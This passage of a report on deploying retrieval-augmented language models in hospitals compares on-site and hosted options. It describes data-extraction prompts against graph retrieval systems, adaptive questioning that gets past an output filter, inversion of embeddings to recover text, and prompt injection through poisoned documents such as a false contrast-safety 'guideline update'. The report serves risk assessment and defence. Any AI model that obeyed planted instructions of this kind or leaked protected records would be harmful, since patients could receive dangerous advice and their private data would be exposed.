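The attack prompts requested a list of entities and relationships, which is the kind of information a graph stores. Most of the text that the graph systems repeated word for word came from descriptions the indexing model had written, not from the original documents. The leak is still serious, because a variant of the attack that targeted particular diseases extracted more than 27% of all the entities in the medical graph with 250 questions.

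An attack that asked the model to "repeat all the context" exposed about 1% of the retrieved medical entities, while one that asked for complete, unsummarised descriptions exposed 69%. A site that tests its system with only one obvious prompt could easily conclude that it is safe.

Filtering the output does not solve the problem either. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested a guard that deletes any run of eight words matching a protected document. It stopped all copying of longer passages, but an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous reply, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts with Qwen3-8B and 31.7% with Qwen2.5-3B.

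On-site protection therefore depends mostly on access rights. If these are correct, staff who extract text get only what they could already open. The remaining danger is bulk copying, which limiting the number of questions and reviewing the audit log can catch. There is little published research on this case. Only 16 of the 118 studies in the survey considered an authorised user as the attacker, and only 11 let the attacker adapt over several questions, so the improvements reported in 108 of the studies are weak evidence.

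### Text recovered from embeddings

Some organisations keep their documents on site but store the embeddings in a hosted database, assuming that the numbers reveal nothing. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested this assumption with an existing attack that uses two models. The first generates a guess at the text from its embedding. The second embeds the guess, compares the result with the original embedding and revises the text, up to five times. Training both models for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small took about 62 hours on five workstation graphics cards.

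The attack reconstructed 47.4% of 800 short health questions exactly, ignoring capitalization. It reconstructed 31.6% with Mistral's hosted embedding model and 14.8% with GTR-base, an older open model that runs locally. The questions were 60 to 80 characters long and often had a predictable form, such as "What are the symptoms of...". Stored passages are often ten times as long, and in a test on clinical notes described in the survey, a ready-made version of the attack recovered almost nothing.

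The vectors of users' questions are therefore most at risk, because a hosted database receives them with every search. Anna Keller's name and eGFR would fit in a text of about that length. Someone who steals a complete local store doesn't need this attack, because the store normally keeps the passages next to their embeddings.

Many vector indexes only mark a record as deleted and keep its embedding until someone rebuilds the index. One study in the survey recovered some text from these embeddings, but none after the system changed the encryption keys. A site that has to erase a patient's data should also clear its backups, logs and saved prompt caches.

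### Instructions hidden in documents

Because the user's question and the retrieved text share one prompt, a model may follow an instruction in either. Someone could add a false "guideline update" to a hospital's document store, claiming that contrast is safe at any level of kidney function. The model would process it the same way on a local server as on a hosted one.

*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) tests such attacks with 9,697 medical cases, 582 of which include a poisoned document. The researchers ran it on 13 open-weight models, including several with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and a judge model graded the harm in each answer from 0 to 4. The ratio of moderate to severe harm was higher for poisoned documents than for instructions typed into the question. Defences that reduced the number of successful attacks did not reliably reduce the number of severe ones. The reported rates are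 probably too high, because the judge's output was unreadable in 27% of the adversarial cases and the researchers counted those as unsafe.

In every poisoned case in the test, the search has already retrieved the poisoned document, so the test does not measure how likely retrieval is. That likelihood depends mostly on who can add to the store. Two radiologists could check all 66 entries of the contrast store in an afternoon, but anyone who knows an address at the company can add text to an index of half a million e-mails. Searching by words as well as embeddings makes planting a document somewhat harder, because its text must then match likely questions in both wording and meaning. Where the model can also take actions, a fixed layer that checks commands, like the one at the drying plant, limits the damage.

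### What the law requires

US health privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) do not require a hospital to keep patient data in the building. Section 164.502(e) lets it disclose the data to an outside processor, called a business associate, under a written contract. Under section 164.504(e), the contract must limit how the processor uses the data and require it to protect the data, report breaches, hold subcontractors to the same terms, and return or destroy the data at the end if feasible. In the example, every outside company that receives Anna Keller's question needs such a contract, including the one that only computes embeddings, so the hospital cannot send the question to a consumer chatbot without one. The rules also require the hospital to limit its own staff's access by role and record activity in its systems.

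EU data protection law works similarly but adds limits on location. Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets an organisation use an outside processor that gives sufficient guarantees, acts only on documented instructions, and deletes or returns the data afterwards. Personal data can be sent outside the European Economic Area only under Articles 44 to 49, for example when the European Commission has decided that the destination country protects data adequately, or under safeguards such as standard contractual clauses. Health data need a further justification under Article 9, which medical care can provide. National law can be stricter. Section 393 of Book V of the German Social Code lets health-care providers process patient data in the cloud only in certain countries and only with a recognised security certificate.

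Duties under the EU AI Act do not depend on where the model runs. Article 2 covers deployers, the Act's term for organisations in the EU that use an AI system in their work. For high-risk systems, Article 26 requires deployers to follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and assign competent people to oversee it.

These duties do not apply yet. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, it postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Article 26. For the uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage of patients and screening of job applicants, the new date is 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. High-risk systems that fall under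 EU product laws, such as many medical devices, follow in 2028.

Building a system in-house can add legal duties. Under Article 3, an organisation that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, including for its own use, is a provider. If the system is high-risk, the organisation must take on the risk management, technical documentation and conformity assessment that a vendor would otherwise handle. A hospital that builds its own contrast adviser from an open-weight model and a document store should get legal advice before anyone uses it.

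The law bars an outside service in fairly narrow cases: when the provider won't sign the required contract, when there is no legal basis for transferring the data abroad, or when a specific rule forbids it, as rules on classified information often do. A law firm's agreement with a client can also forbid it. In most other cases, an outside service is lawful but takes more work to justify, because the organisation must assess the provider, document the decision and answer for it after a breach.

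### Options between the building and a public service

An organisation can rent a server with graphics cards from a cloud company and run an open-weight model on it in its own account. No model provider sees the prompts, but the cloud company controls the hardware and is still a data processor, so the organisation needs a contract with it. This arrangement suits a site that cannot house a server or needs one for only part of the day.

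Another option is a commercial model under an agreement that the provider will not keep prompts or answers. The provider still handles the text while it computes the answer, but anyone who later stole its logs would not find the text there. Such an agreement can also protect against court orders to preserve data. In 2025, a US court hearing a copyright suit by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve answers that it would otherwise have deleted. According to OpenAI, the order did not affect business customers with a zero-retention agreement. Providers may set different terms for embeddings, file storage, web search and the chat model, so the buyer should check that the agreement covers each one.

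Confidential computing protects data from the cloud company itself. The processor encrypts the program's memory with a key that the server's administrators cannot read. The customer's software gets a signed measurement of the running program from the hardware and sends data only if the measurement matches the expected value. Some current data-centre graphics cards support this, so a large open-weight model can run this way. The protection is weaker against someone with physical access to the machine. In 2025, researchers extracted secret keys from such processors by attaching equipment to the memory. Confidential computing also does not protect against poisoned documents or staff with excessive access, which affect every option in the same way.

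### Dependence on a provider

A hosted model can become unavailable for reasons unrelated to the customer. According to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, the US Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. A hospital whose assistant depended on one of them would have had to switch models without warning and check the new model's answers while using it. Providers also retire old models on their own schedules. Nobody can remotely withdraw a model file that a site has downloaded, and the model behaves the same way until the operator changes it.

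A single workstation can fail too, so a hospital that relies on one needs a second machine or a tested way of working without it. A commercial service can serve as a backup only if the hospital has already arranged the contracts and decided which questions may be sent to it.

The local operator also takes over work that a provider would otherwise do. Software for running open-weight models has security flaws, and someone on site has to install the fixes. Commercial providers watch for misuse, such as attempts to get instructions for making weapons. On a local system nobody does this unless the operator reviews the logs, which again raises the question of who may read them.

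Safety testing is the largest of these tasks. A provider tests its model before release, though not on the hospital's documents, while many open-weight models come with much less published testing. In the orthopaedic study described earlier, one locally run open-weight model gave harmful answers far more often than another, so the choice of model deserves as much attention as the server. A hospital could start by testing models on a few dozen of its own past questions, adding some documents that contain false instructions, and having clinicians mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them. It would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or search program.
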